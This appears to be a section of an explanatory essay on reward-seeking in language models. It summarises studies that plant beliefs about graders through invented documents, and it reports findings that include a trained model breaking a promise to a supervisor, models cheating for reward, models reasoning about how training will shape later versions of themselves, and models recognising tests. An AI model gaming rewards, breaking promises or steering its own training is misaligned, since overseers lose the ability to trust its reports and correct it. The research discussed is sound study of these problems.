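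The button problem assumes that an agent's goal is reward. If a model has a different goal, such as doing what its user asked, the numbers in the problem won't predict its behaviour. But a model that aims for reward and one that aims to do what its developers intended act alike whenever the reward matches the intention, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader (the automated process that scores answers in training) that rewards a certain style of code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the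 preferences are reversed. If *R* is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is:

Gap = *R*(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants it, grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might conclude that users wanted the same thing and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise that it was being tested.

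To check the method, researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. The average gap rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in a version that had learned to cheat for reward. The shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that a second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, changed much less.

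They then applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

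In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before seeing any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

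This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about what its grader rewards, but it is not evidence that the model's concern ends with the episode. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect another goal. The robot that goes to corner A during training so that it can go to corner B later would also follow the grader. The invented documents changed only what the models believed the grader rewards. Documents that changed whether a model believes the grader can still modify it might separate the two motives, since the robot would stop pleasing a grader that could no longer modify it.

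The results also don't show which decision theory a model uses. A fitness-seeker that wants reward on the episode presses the button if it uses CDT and may refrain if it uses EDT, but both would show a large gap in this test.

### Reasoning about later models

Some models consider what happens after the episode. Højmark and Newman noticed this in transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and describe it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). The model occasionally reasoned that developers might use its output for training, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models.

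Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but they point out that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. They guess that this reasoning developed from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. They report that it happens occasionally, but that doesn't show how often it changes what the model does.

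OpenAI has published similar examples from the training of an internal model. In some, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or added warnings with training in mind. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for an output to be excluded from training, or for a negative reward for an attempt. An agent that wanted only the reward for its current episode would have no reason to ask for less of it, so these requests are some of the clearest signs that a model's concerns can extend beyond that reward.

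Other behaviour would be more ambiguous. Suppose a model in training has to choose between the answer it believes is right and the answer it thinks will be rewarded. It might give the second answer to keep training from making it less honest. But a model that wanted only reward in that episode would give the same answer, so the choice alone wouldn't show which motive the model had.

In all of these cases, the model's output affects the later model causally, through the training update, so this is not acausal trade. A CDT agent would reason the same way if it cared about what later models do. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves, which suggests one way that such concern could arise.

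The published examples are therefore evidence about what models value, and they are a reason not to assume that a model trained on single episodes will have time-limited myopia. Acausal cooperation doesn't require a model to care about its successors' goals, so a model that never thought about those goals could still refrain from pressing the button.

LCDT would block much of the reasoning in these transcripts. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence other agents' decisions, so if its causal graph marked a later model's actions as decisions, it would have no reason to try to shape them.

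### Distinguishing the possible explanations

No published study appears to have observed a language model giving up reward in one episode because it took its choice as evidence about what happens in other episodes. Krueger and colleagues' learners came to cooperate with their own later selves, but they were very simple programs that didn't reason. Kundu and colleagues' models did reason about correlation, but only within one game, and the game's points had no effect on their training. A model that pursues real reward gains none from such points, so it may choose whatever it predicts an evaluator would like to see.

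That guess can also be wrong. Researchers at OpenAI note that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. By the end of one capabilities-focused training run, the model's reasoning about its situation was so elaborate that, in some scenarios, the researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

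A refusal to cooperate is just as hard to interpret. GPT 5.4 mini's constant defection could come from CDT, from a habit of giving the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, or from doubt about the score. Kundu and colleagues also described the two players in their instructions as "independently trying to maximize" their own points, which might have led a model to treat the choices as unconnected. The same model might cooperate in a situation that didn't resemble a textbook example. An agent would also defect here if it had learned to cheat on acausal deals, as Xu and Hubinger wanted, or if it hid its willingness to cooperate because it expected its developers to object.

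An experimenter could rule out some of these explanations by running different versions of the button problem, with real reward and an agent that believed what it was told. The table shows what each kind of agent should do if it is confident that its copies reason as it does. The first three kinds care only about their own episode.

| Version | CDT | EDT | UDT | Cares about whoever plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
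| A copy played before, and its choice is hidden | Press | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| A copy played before, and its choice is visible | Press | Press | Refrain | Refrain |
| A coin toss decided the previous choice, and an unrelated system plays next | Press | Press | Press | Refrain |

A model that refrained only in the first version would be cooperating because of correlation. A model that refrained in all of them would probably just be considerate, or think the experimenter wanted it to be. The experimenter would also have to keep the model from working out the purpose of the test, which is difficult with models that reason about graders without being told to. Changing the model's beliefs through invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, might work better than describing each version in a prompt.
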